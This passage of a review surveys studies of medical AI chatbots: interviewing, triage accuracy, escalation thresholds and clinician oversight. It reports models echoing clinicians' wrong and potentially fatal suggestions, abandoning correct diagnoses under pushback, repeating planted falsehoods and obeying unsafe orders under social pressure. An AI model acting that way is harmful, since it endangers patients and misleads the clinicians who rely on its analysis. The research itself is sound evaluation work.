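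Better questioning can recover some of the missing facts. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. The baseline version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions, left users to decide what to tell it. The other four drew out more information, two by asking the standard questions that medical students learn, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse, and two by choosing their own questions.

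An answer counted as correct if the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user reported getting from a clinician. By this measure, the four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the baseline. The versions with standard questions scored 77.5% and those that chose their own scored 72.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Asking questions at all seems to have mattered more than asking the standard ones. But asking does not always help. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by up to 11.3%.

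Only 1,228 of SymptomAI's 13,917 participants, or about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it, so the evidence is weaker than the total number of participants suggests. In 517 of these cases, physicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists of possible diagnoses than the chatbot, but they could not ask their own questions. The study is good evidence that an interview improves diagnosis. However, most of the illnesses were everyday ones, and a top-five score doesn't measure whether the chatbot would send the rare emergency to hospital in time.

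### Misleading information

Clinicians who consult an AI often already have a theory and may include it in their question. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the theory is wrong. They used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering.

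The researchers first gave each model the case alone. They then gave it the case with the diagnoses and next steps that the journal's experts had considered, and separately with those of an imaginary inexperienced clinician. The clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis and included steps that could delay it or hurt the patient. The researchers instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. They ran every combination 20 times.

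After the expert input, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it from the experts' list. After the poor input, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, but the models differed widely. GPT-4o's rate fell 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

Clinicians also graded how much harm each of the 246 bad suggestions could do, on a World Health Organization scale from mild harm to death. When a second clinician graded 114 suggestions independently, agreement was fairly good (a kappa of 0.72). For three of the configurations, the table shows the share of bad suggestions that each repeated in at least one of the 20 runs.

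| Potential harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

It is strict to count a suggestion that a model makes even once in 20 runs. By this standard, the average share of potentially fatal suggestions across all the models was 32.1%, compared with 5.3% when counting only those that a model repeated in more than half of its runs. A hospital could therefore run each question several times and keep only the recommendations that recur. The same filter kept 73.1% of the experts' helpful suggestions, so it would also discard some good advice.

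A simpler remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. In the three models Lopez and colleagues tested this way, such prompts recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses and greatly reduced repetition of suggestions with mild or moderate potential harm, but did not reliably reduce repetition of potentially fatal ones. GPT-5 without reasoning repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal suggestions before the prompt change and between 37.0% and 51.9% after it, depending on the new prompt.

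This kind of copying is harder to spot than flattery such as "you're right", because the chatbot repeats the doctor's own idea as part of what looks like an independent analysis. The doctor may then mistake it for a second opinion.

A model that ignored clinicians would resist their bad suggestions, but it would also miss their valid corrections. In a further experiment, a simulated clinician argued with the model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with extended reasoning was only partly an improvement. It gave up a correct diagnosis only about 6% of the time, but when its own diagnosis was wrong, it accepted the right one in only about 26% of cases.

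The journal's cases are much more unusual than those in ordinary practice, and the researchers wrote the bad suggestions themselves. Some models may also have seen the published cases in training. Lopez and colleagues reasonably argue that this would have helped the models keep the correct diagnosis, so bad input may do more harm than the researchers measured.

Falsehoods can also come from the patient's record. In 2025, Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested six models on 300 simulated cases that contained an invented disease, laboratory value or physical sign. Without safeguards, models repeated or elaborated on the invention in up to 83% of cases (Medical Economics, 2025). A one-sentence warning that some of the information might be wrong reduced these errors but did not eliminate them (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*).

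Testing models with an invented disease is artificial, because real records more often contain plausible mistakes. A more realistic follow-up in 2026 inserted one false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes. In one note, the false advice was for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to "drink cold milk". Nine models frequently repeated such advice, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that a claim's wording affects these models' responses more than its correctness does. Sivanathan and colleagues cite similar evidence from a benchmark of 10,932 questions, on which average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the researchers added a plausible falsehood.

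The same Mount Sinai group has studied how models respond to unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of 20 models on 601 cases. Of these, 501 were variants of 50 invented scenarios and 100 came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of US hospital records. The models chose between harmful actions and safe ones, which included checking or escalating the order. Brief reminders to verify or escalate reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

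*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment. The experiment compared neutral requests with six kinds of social pressure, such as an appeal to authority. Pressure raised harmful choices from 9.6% to 16%, according to *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a later paper by other researchers. The reminders therefore roughly cancelled the effect of the pressure, although the two sets of averages may not cover the same runs. Nordqvist describes the models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, but the earlier account included proprietary ones.

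The experiment produced more than 10 million answers by running the same situations repeatedly. In about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs, the type of answer varied, sometimes between safe and harmful. A single safe answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the same order again.

Reminders helped less in MedGuard, a test that put 1,000 questions about fairness, privacy, truthfulness and resistance to manipulation to 16 models. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that instructions to behave safely brought only limited and inconsistent gains. This may be because the Mount Sinai reminders pointed to a specific action, checking or escalating, that was among the options. An instruction to be safe gives a model less guidance when the task is, for example, to predict the same risk of death for two patients who differ only in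 race.

### Changing information

Illness changes over days, so a decision that was good one day may not be good the next. Simulated clinical environments, such as the one Luo and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, try to reproduce this by making the model work through a case step by step. Sivanathan and colleagues object that even the most advanced of these simulators supply the clinical facts, so they don't fully test whether a model notices missing information.

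The rules of a simulation can also exclude safe behaviour. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a model interviews a simulated outpatient for up to 15 turns. At the fifteenth turn, it must give a diagnosis and a list of drugs, even if it still lacks information. This keeps the test manageable, but the test cannot show whether the model would order a blood test or consult a colleague first.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 cases to test what AI systems would have recommended at each stage. The cases comprised 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. For the hospital patients, the systems made recommendations at admission and on each later day with new results. They received only the information available to staff by then, without the doctors' opinions or plans, and recommended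 tests, treatment and where the patient should go.

An LLM judge rated the potential harm of each decision based on the evidence available when it was made. Because LLMs are unreliable judges of harm, three annotators with clinical backgrounds also rated each decision in 300 complete paths, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The researchers used the human ratings to correct the LLM judge's figures.

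Among the hospital cases in which a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for the teaching cases. The most common fault was leaving out an urgent action. For example, a system might omit a drug against blood clots on the first day of a heart attack but still be scored as correct on the final diagnosis because it named the heart attack at discharge.

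A path with more decisions has more chances to include an unsafe one. If each of four decisions had a 20% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, 59% of paths would contain at least one unsafe decision. The percentages for the three sources are also hard to compare because they come from different sets of models. Data rules and the study's design excluded the two strongest models from the tests on MIMIC-IV and the teaching cases. Chen and colleagues give no comparable figure for the patients' own doctors, some of whom presumably made unsafe decisions too.

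The records also could not reflect the systems' decisions, even though the information in them changed over time. A model that ordered a test the real doctors never did got no result, and the patient's condition followed its original course whatever the model recommended.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether feedback can get a system to make safe decisions again after an error. They continued 150 cases from the first error, using different kinds of feedback. Telling the system only that its decision had been rejected fixed 24.8% of the errors, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. However, a new, unrelated safety problem appeared within the next two decisions after 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. The researchers suspect that systems keep following a correction after newer results have made it out of date.

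The weakest part of the audit is its definition of harm. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, they barely agreed on which ones carried moderate or severe potential harm (kappa 0.16). The LLM judge classified 50.0% of all decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physicians' standard. The finding that good diagnoses can hide bad decisions would probably hold with a different panel of doctors, but the exact percentages might change.

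### Results from older models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.0, Gemini 3 and the Claude 4.5 models. The figures from Auger and Scott, SymptomAI, and Lopez and colleagues therefore describe older products, as do those for the six models in the 2025 test of invented details. The newest OpenAI model in the decision-path audit, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from a more recent generation, but OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.

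Some of the weaknesses have probably shrunk, because the newer models in Lopez and colleagues' test resisted bad suggestions much better than GPT-4o. But better diagnosis does not necessarily make decisions safer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis for 91.6% of the Chinese hospital patients, but 35.2% of the paths to those diagnoses included a potentially unsafe decision. The tests are easier to reuse than their results. Auger and Scott can generate new patients whenever a company updates its model, and they keep their code private so that future models cannot train on it.

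### Requirements for a better test

Sivanathan and colleagues propose three requirements for tests of AI that triages patients without a clinician. The first is that the simulated patient leaves out facts to a controlled degree, while the evaluator knows the true diagnosis and the right level of care. Auger and Scott's transcripts omit facts in this way, but a complete test would also let the model request the missing facts and record whether it did.

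The second requirement is to weight errors by how serious their consequences are, as NOHARM does with its severity weights. Sivanathan and colleagues would also give credit for asking about warning signs, stating that the information is insufficient and reaching a safe decision in few turns. They would score the model's actions and ignore its explanations of its reasoning, which can be unreliable.

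Evaluations must also penalise over-triage, because it crowds emergency departments and leads to further tests. Auger and Scott's measure of unsafe triage covers only patients with real emergencies, so a model that sent every patient with a headache to hospital would get a perfect score. Their other results show that caution has drawbacks. GPT-5.2 missed fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini but recommended brain MRI scans for 20% of younger patients with typical migraine, compared with 4% for the smaller model.

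The third requirement is to validate the simulator before trusting it. Clinicians should be unable to tell its transcripts from real ones, and rare dangerous illnesses should appear about as often, and in as many forms, as they do in real life. Auger and Scott deliberately depart from real-life frequencies by including equal numbers of cases for all 33 diagnoses. This is a sensible way to study rare emergencies, since a realistic sample of 1,000 headaches would contain very few, but it means their overall rates don't apply to a real clinic. Scores on the simulator should also predict how real patients fare, which is the hardest condition to meet. To check this, researchers would have to follow patients who used several systems with different scores. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that until someone does, a good score should only qualify a system for further testing.

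## Rules for handing a case to a clinician

An AI system that talks to patients needs a rule for when to escalate a case to a clinician. Escalating too rarely gives false reassurance to people with dangerous conditions, while escalating too often leaves clinicians doing the work the system was supposed to save them.

### What can trigger escalation

The simplest trigger is a fixed list of red flags, such as crushing chest pain or sudden weakness on one side of the body. When the patient mentions one, the system stops and hands the case to a clinician. Clinicians can read and debate the list and test every entry. But this rule misses dangers that are not on the list and symptoms that the patient never mentions, as in the headache simulations.

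An alert can also fail when the patient does mention the danger. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is supposed to show an alert directing people at high risk of suicide to the 988 crisis line. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on seven cases of suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variants with test results and 16 without. The alert appeared in 41 of the 224 conversations. For one patient who had named a method, it appeared in all 16 conversations without test results and in none of the 16 with them, although blood tests have little bearing on suicide risk.

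In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni called the suicide alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The totals only weakly support that. The alert appeared in 17% of conversations in which the patient had named a method and in 20% of the others, so it looks more erratic than inverted, which is still a serious fault.

Other systems escalate when their confidence falls below a set level. K Health's AI questions patients before a telemedicine visit. It suggests a diagnosis and treatment only when it is highly confident, which is about 80% of the time, according to Medical Economics (2025).

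Escalating low-confidence answers to a clinician works only if low confidence tends to accompany mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots judged the urgency of 112 psychiatric cases and rated their own confidence. They rated it high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. Escalating every answer with lower confidence would have sent about 73 answers to a clinician without catching any of those 23. Other ways of estimating confidence, such as checking whether repeated runs agree, may work better than asking the model.

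Confidence in the top diagnosis can also be the wrong measure. A chatbot might correctly estimate a 95% chance that a headache is a migraine, but a brain haemorrhage could account for most of the remaining 5%. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that the useful measure is confidence that the dangerous alternatives have been ruled out.

A developer can also train a model to decide when to escalate, using past cases that show where the AI and clinicians each went wrong. Finally, the patient can ask for a human. This needs no estimate of risk, and it helps people who feel the chatbot has misunderstood them. But it relies on the patient to recognize the danger, and some patients dismiss their symptoms as stress or don't want to waste anyone's time.

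A system can escalate when any of these triggers fires. It will then catch at least as many emergencies as the best single trigger, but it will also raise every trigger's false alarms.

### Where to set the threshold

A simple comparison between the harm of a miss and the burden of a review gives a threshold for escalating. Let p be the chance that the patient has a dangerous condition and q the chance that a clinician who reviews the case catches it. Let M be the harm of a miss and E the burden of a review, which includes the clinician's time, any needless tests and the delay for other patients.

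Without escalation, the expected cost is p × M. With escalation, someone pays for the review, and the clinician still misses the condition with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is E + p × (1 − q) × M. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

E + p × (1 − q) × M < p × M

which simplifies to

p × q × M > E

The system should therefore escalate when p is greater than E / (q × M). If a miss is 200 times as bad as a review and the clinician catches 90% of dangerous conditions, the threshold is 1 / (0.9 × 200), or about 0.56%, so even a patient with a 1% chance of having a dangerous condition should see a clinician.

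The ratio of M to E is a value judgement that strongly affects the threshold. If a miss is judged 1,000 times as bad as a review, the threshold falls to 0.11%. If instead the reviewer is less reliable, with q at 50%, the threshold rises to 1%. Fewer patients are then sent for review, because a review that often misses the danger is worth less. It is usually better to improve the review.

The chance p is the hardest number to estimate. A system that uses this rule has to distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 0.8%. Checking that it can takes a lot of data, because among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 0.5%, only about five will have the condition.

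The formula also assumes that the system must decide now, when it could ask the patient a question first. Asking how quickly a headache came on takes far less effort than a review and could change p a great deal. But choosing good questions is difficult. Sivanathan and colleagues note that a system that always asks the most informative question can do worse than one that plans ahead, because sometimes no single answer is decisive.

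### What escalation can promise

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool flagged 18 of the 20 who were seriously ill and 98 of the other 980. Suppose every flagged patient sees a clinician who recognises 90% of emergencies. On average, the clinician recognises 16.2 of the 18. The other 3.8 of the 20 are missed, two because the tool did not flag them and 1.8 because the clinician did not recognise the emergency.

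The whole process catches only 81% of emergencies, although a vendor could truthfully advertise that this system escalates 90% of them to a doctor. Even a perfect clinician could not help the two emergency patients whom the tool never flagged. A clinician as skilled as the one in this process would miss two emergencies if they saw all 1,000 patients. Using the tool instead avoids 884 reviews but misses 1.8 more emergencies.

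Whether that is a good trade depends on the threshold. Before the tool is used, each patient has a 2% chance of being seriously ill, which is above the 0.56% threshold, so everyone should get a review. Among the 884 patients without a flag, the chance is 2 in 884, or 0.23%, so by the formula they can go without one. But if a miss is 500 times as bad as a review, the threshold drops to 0.22%, and the unflagged patients need a review too.

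The clinic could also make the tool more cautious. The table shows the effect, assuming that the risk scores of ill and well patients follow two overlapping bell curves, a common simplification, and that the clinician still recognises 90% of the emergencies.

| Emergencies escalated (of 20) | Other patients escalated | Total reviews | Emergencies missed in the end | Extra reviews per extra emergency caught |
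|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42 | 58 | 5.6 | – |
| 18 | 98 | 116 | 3.8 | about 30 |
| 19 | 176 | 195 | 2.9 | about 90 |
| 19.8 | 398 | 418 | 2.2 | about 310 |

The last few emergencies take many reviews to catch because they look most like ordinary cases. If a missed emergency is weighted 200 times as heavily as a review, increasing the number of reviews from 116 to 195 is worthwhile, but increasing it further to 418 is not. The 0.56% threshold corresponds to about 230 reviews.

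The table is also optimistic, because a clinician with nearly four times as many reviews may do each one less carefully. If the clinician recognised 80% of emergencies instead of 90% at 418 reviews, the process would miss 4.2 emergencies, more than with 116 reviews.

When the system sends people to emergency care without contacting a clinician itself, the handoff also depends on the patient going. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 53% of patients whom the tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. Some of them presumably did not need one. But if the 18 flagged patients in the example followed the advice no more often, only about 8 would arrive, and the process would miss about 12 of the 20.

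### Learning when to defer

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Researchers judge such a system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and by its error rate on those cases. If the model is right more often when its confidence is higher, a stricter threshold lowers both. The method doesn't account for the clinician's ability, though, so it may hand over cases that the clinician is even more likely than the model to get wrong.

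Learning to defer takes into account the clinician's accuracy as well as the AI's. Suppose an AI is right about 70% of unusual rashes and 90% of common ones, while the clinic's doctors are right about 60% and 98%. A rule based only on the AI's confidence would send the unusual rashes to the doctors and leave the common ones to the AI. If the two kinds were equally frequent, 75% of patients would get the right diagnosis. Sending the common rashes to the doctors and leaving the unusual ones to the AI would raise that to 84%.

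The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Google researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It works alongside an existing AI that scores X-rays or mammograms for signs of disease. CoDoC learns from past cases, using the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis for each, to identify at which scores the AI is more accurate and at which the clinicians are. It then assigns each new case to the AI or a clinician using the AI's score, not the image.

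The researchers used stored British mammograms to compare CoDoC with the standard practice of having two readers and settling their disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives with the same rate of missed cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems they tested.

These are good results, but they rely on decisions that clinicians had already made on a normal mix of cases. Clinicians who receive only the cases the AI hands over may behave differently. It would also be harder to build something like CoDoC for a medical chatbot, because many primary care patients get better without anyone confirming what was wrong, whereas cancer screening eventually reveals who had cancer. The rule would need new data whenever the company replaced the chatbot's model or the clinic's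 doctors changed.

### Guarantees based on past patients

Some methods, such as the widely used conformal prediction family, offer a statistical guarantee. A developer sets the threshold using past patients whose diagnoses are known, for example so that the system escalates at least 95% of emergencies. A new emergency then also has at least a 95% chance of being escalated, provided that past and future patients come from the same population and could have arrived in any order. This holds even if the underlying model is poor, although a poor model will raise many more false alarms.

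But the guarantee is an average over all emergencies. If 3% of them are aortic dissections (tears in the body's main artery), the system could miss every dissection and still meet the guarantee. A developer can try to set a separate guarantee for each condition, but rare conditions provide too little data. Even if the system escalated all ten past cases of a rare disease, its true miss rate for that disease could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

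The guarantee can also fail when the tool is used on a new population. In the example clinic, about 1 in 440 of the patients who are not escalated is seriously ill. On the ward described earlier, where 200 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, the same tool would leave 740 patients without review, and 20 of them, or 1 in 37, would be seriously ill. This comparison assumes that the tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. In practice they may change too, for instance because older people more often have heart attacks without chest pain.

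### Agreement above a confidence threshold

A 2026 study by Saenz and colleagues, discussed by Sivanathan and colleagues, tested a confidence threshold on an autonomous primary care system in telemedicine. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters above the threshold and in 87.0% of the encounters it excluded. The study was blinded, so the clinicians could not have copied the AI.

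The AI's confidence was clearly informative, since disagreement was about three and a half times as common below the threshold. The threshold also removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged to be unrelated to the correct diagnosis, but nearly one in five of these worst errors still passed with high confidence.

Agreement between the AI and a clinician also doesn't show that either is right. If both make the same mistake, it counts as a success, and when they disagree, the AI may be correct. Doctors often disagree with each other too. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (2023), an earlier study of 102,059 online visits, physicians who adjudicated a sample of the cases reached a consensus diagnosis in only 58.2% of them. The clinicians in that study saw the AI's suggestions before deciding, which may have inflated the agreement figures.

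As with other diagnostic scores, the 96.3% doesn't show how urgently the patients needed care or how dangerous the 40 or so disagreements were.

Saenz and colleagues also selected encounters that focused on a single problem and ended in a fairly definite diagnosis. This selection is reasonable for a first test of routine care, but it excludes patients with vague or multiple complaints, for whom the escalation rule matters most.

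### Do chatbots send emergencies to emergency care?

People already use chatbots to help decide whether they need a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, cites a survey of people who get health information from AI. In that survey, 41% said a major reason they used AI was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

In January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 variants each and collected 960 answers. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, added obstacles to getting care, or included a remark that could sway the answer, such as someone playing down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already agreed on the right level for each case, or on two acceptable levels for borderline cases. The table covers the 480 answers to cases with a single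 right level.

| Right level of care | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported 51.6% under-triage rate represents 33 errors in only 64 answers about two illnesses. Of these errors, 28 concerned an asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate set of textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection), ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in 128 answers. Combining the two sets gives an under-triage rate of 17%. Because the researchers chose the cases, neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general.

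The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with test results, blood oxygen was low and carbon dioxide slightly high, which can mean the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers, often noting that the patient could speak in full sentences.

The over-triage was fairly mild. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), the patients who should have stayed at home got advice such as booking an appointment, and none was sent to an emergency room. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of these cases when it had only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it also had test results. Missing information therefore led it to over-triage mild illness more often. The models in the headache simulations instead under-triaged more emergencies when they had less information.

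In borderline cases, adding a remark intended to sway the recommendation raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out important differences.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also said it had built the product for multi-turn conversations and released it only to a limited group. The point about multi-turn conversations has some merit, because the prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

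Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 cases, without the added variations, to six newer general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice, and asked for either a letter choice or an ordinary written answer. Two LLM judges assigned each written answer to one of the four levels. The last column covers the four cases behind the 51.6%, two versions each of the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis.

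| Wording | Answer | Acceptable level, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Written | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Written | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the first row and the last. For every error in the last row, the judges read the model's answer as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. A human reviewer considered a sample of these answers safe.

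The score for such an answer depends on how evaluators treat conditional advice, which appeared in 60% of the written answers. A patient who owns a meter and follows the instructions will probably reach hospital in time. But the patient must apply the escalation rule, and someone who is confused or very ill may not be able to. It is too generous to count the answer as a successful escalation, though calling it a failure seems too harsh.

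Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question whether the asthma attack was an emergency, because their reviewer did not think it was. That objection is stronger for the version of the case without test results, which the models often under-triaged in every format. When the models had the results and answered by choosing a letter, all six sent the patient to the emergency department every time. These models may simply be better than ChatGPT Health was in January, when it seems to have run on the small model GPT-5-mini. The retest cannot confirm this because it did not include ChatGPT Health.

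The effect of format can be erratic. In an earlier experiment by the same team, using another asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The team first concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but withdrew that general claim after the larger retest suggested the opposite.

Somewhat newer models still miss emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Across all cases, the models over-triaged between 5.3% and 7.3%. Each model gave only 50 answers to high-risk cases, so the true under-triage rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be from about 2% to 19%. *Large language models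 for late-life depression* reported under-triage rates of 10.0% for ChatGPT, 15.6% for Gemini and 22.2% for the Chinese chatbot Doubao, with over-triage rates of 7.8% to 11.1%.

Overall accuracy can be misleading here too. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models reached an accuracy of 89.11%, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies. A rule that sent every patient to the emergency department would have been 50% accurate and missed no emergencies. Few ordinary patients have an emergency, so the same rule would be wrong for most of them.

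Almost all of these tests judge a single reply, although a chatbot can ask questions and revise its advice. *CARE-Bench* reveals the patient's story in stages to test whether the advice changes as it should. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its decision. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work.

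## Clinician sign-off and live supervision

Many developers of systems that talk to patients have a clinician look at every case, at least at first, instead of using an escalation rule to choose which cases a clinician sees. They promise that a named, licensed clinician will be accountable for a wrong diagnosis or prescription, and that this clinician will catch the AI's errors before they hurt anyone. These promises are easy to confuse. The first requires little more than a signature, but the second depends on what the clinician can see, how much time they have and whether they resist automation bias.

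### Review after the conversation

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research chatbot that interviews patients and works out what may be wrong with them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version designed for asynchronous oversight, in which a clinician reviews and approves the AI's work after the conversation and before any advice reaches the patient.

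g-AMIE begins with a general history, covering the main complaint, other symptoms, and the patient's medical, family and social background. Once it has enough for a provisional list of diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it asks narrower questions to tell the candidates apart and updates the list as it goes. It then summarises what it has heard, lets the patient correct the summary and ask questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

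A second LLM process, the guardrail agent, checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individualised medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient. The overseeing physician reads the transcript, the note and the message, arranged left to right on one screen called the "clinician cockpit". The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

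Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors who played patients in 60 written scenarios. The actors played each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician with only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under g-AMIE's rules, so they interviewed by text, held back all advice, and wrote a note and a draft message. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

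| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualised advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct, according to an LLM judge | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
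| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. But the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study, and doctors rarely consult by typing, so the time saved compared with an ordinary visit is unknown.

### How well the reviewers caught errors

The cases that g-AMIE prepared were the best after review mostly because they were already the best before it. The reviewers' edits improved its diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits helped more often when a clinician had done the interview, perhaps only because those notes left more room for improvement.

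The panel considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in half of the g-AMIE cases. In another 26 cases (43.3%), it thought the reviewer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately. The remaining four contained too little information.

Reviewers did better with factual errors. g-AMIE's notes sometimes contained invented or misremembered details, at about the same rate as the clinicians' notes. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected such details. This makes sense because reviewers could check the notes against the transcript on the same screen, but nothing there would show them that the plan lacked an important test.

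It is unclear how far these results apply to real supervision. Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study "likely underestimates clinicians' capabilities". Nobody had trained the interviewers to withhold advice or the reviewers to use the cockpit, and physicians in particular are used to giving advice as they go. One told an actor playing a patient with epilepsy to get a blood test for a dose change before the reviewer had approved it. Reviewers and raters may also have pictured different clinics, with different tests available. The unfamiliar task therefore partly explains both the low marks for editing and g-AMIE's lead over the clinicians. Still, the study gives no evidence that a physician's sign-off reliably improves the work of a good AI system, even though signing off makes the physician responsible for that work.

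Reviewing a case after the interview also makes the patient wait. Reviewers complained that they had too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. A system that withholds individual advice needs an exception for emergencies, because a patient whose interview reveals one needs to know immediately.

### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

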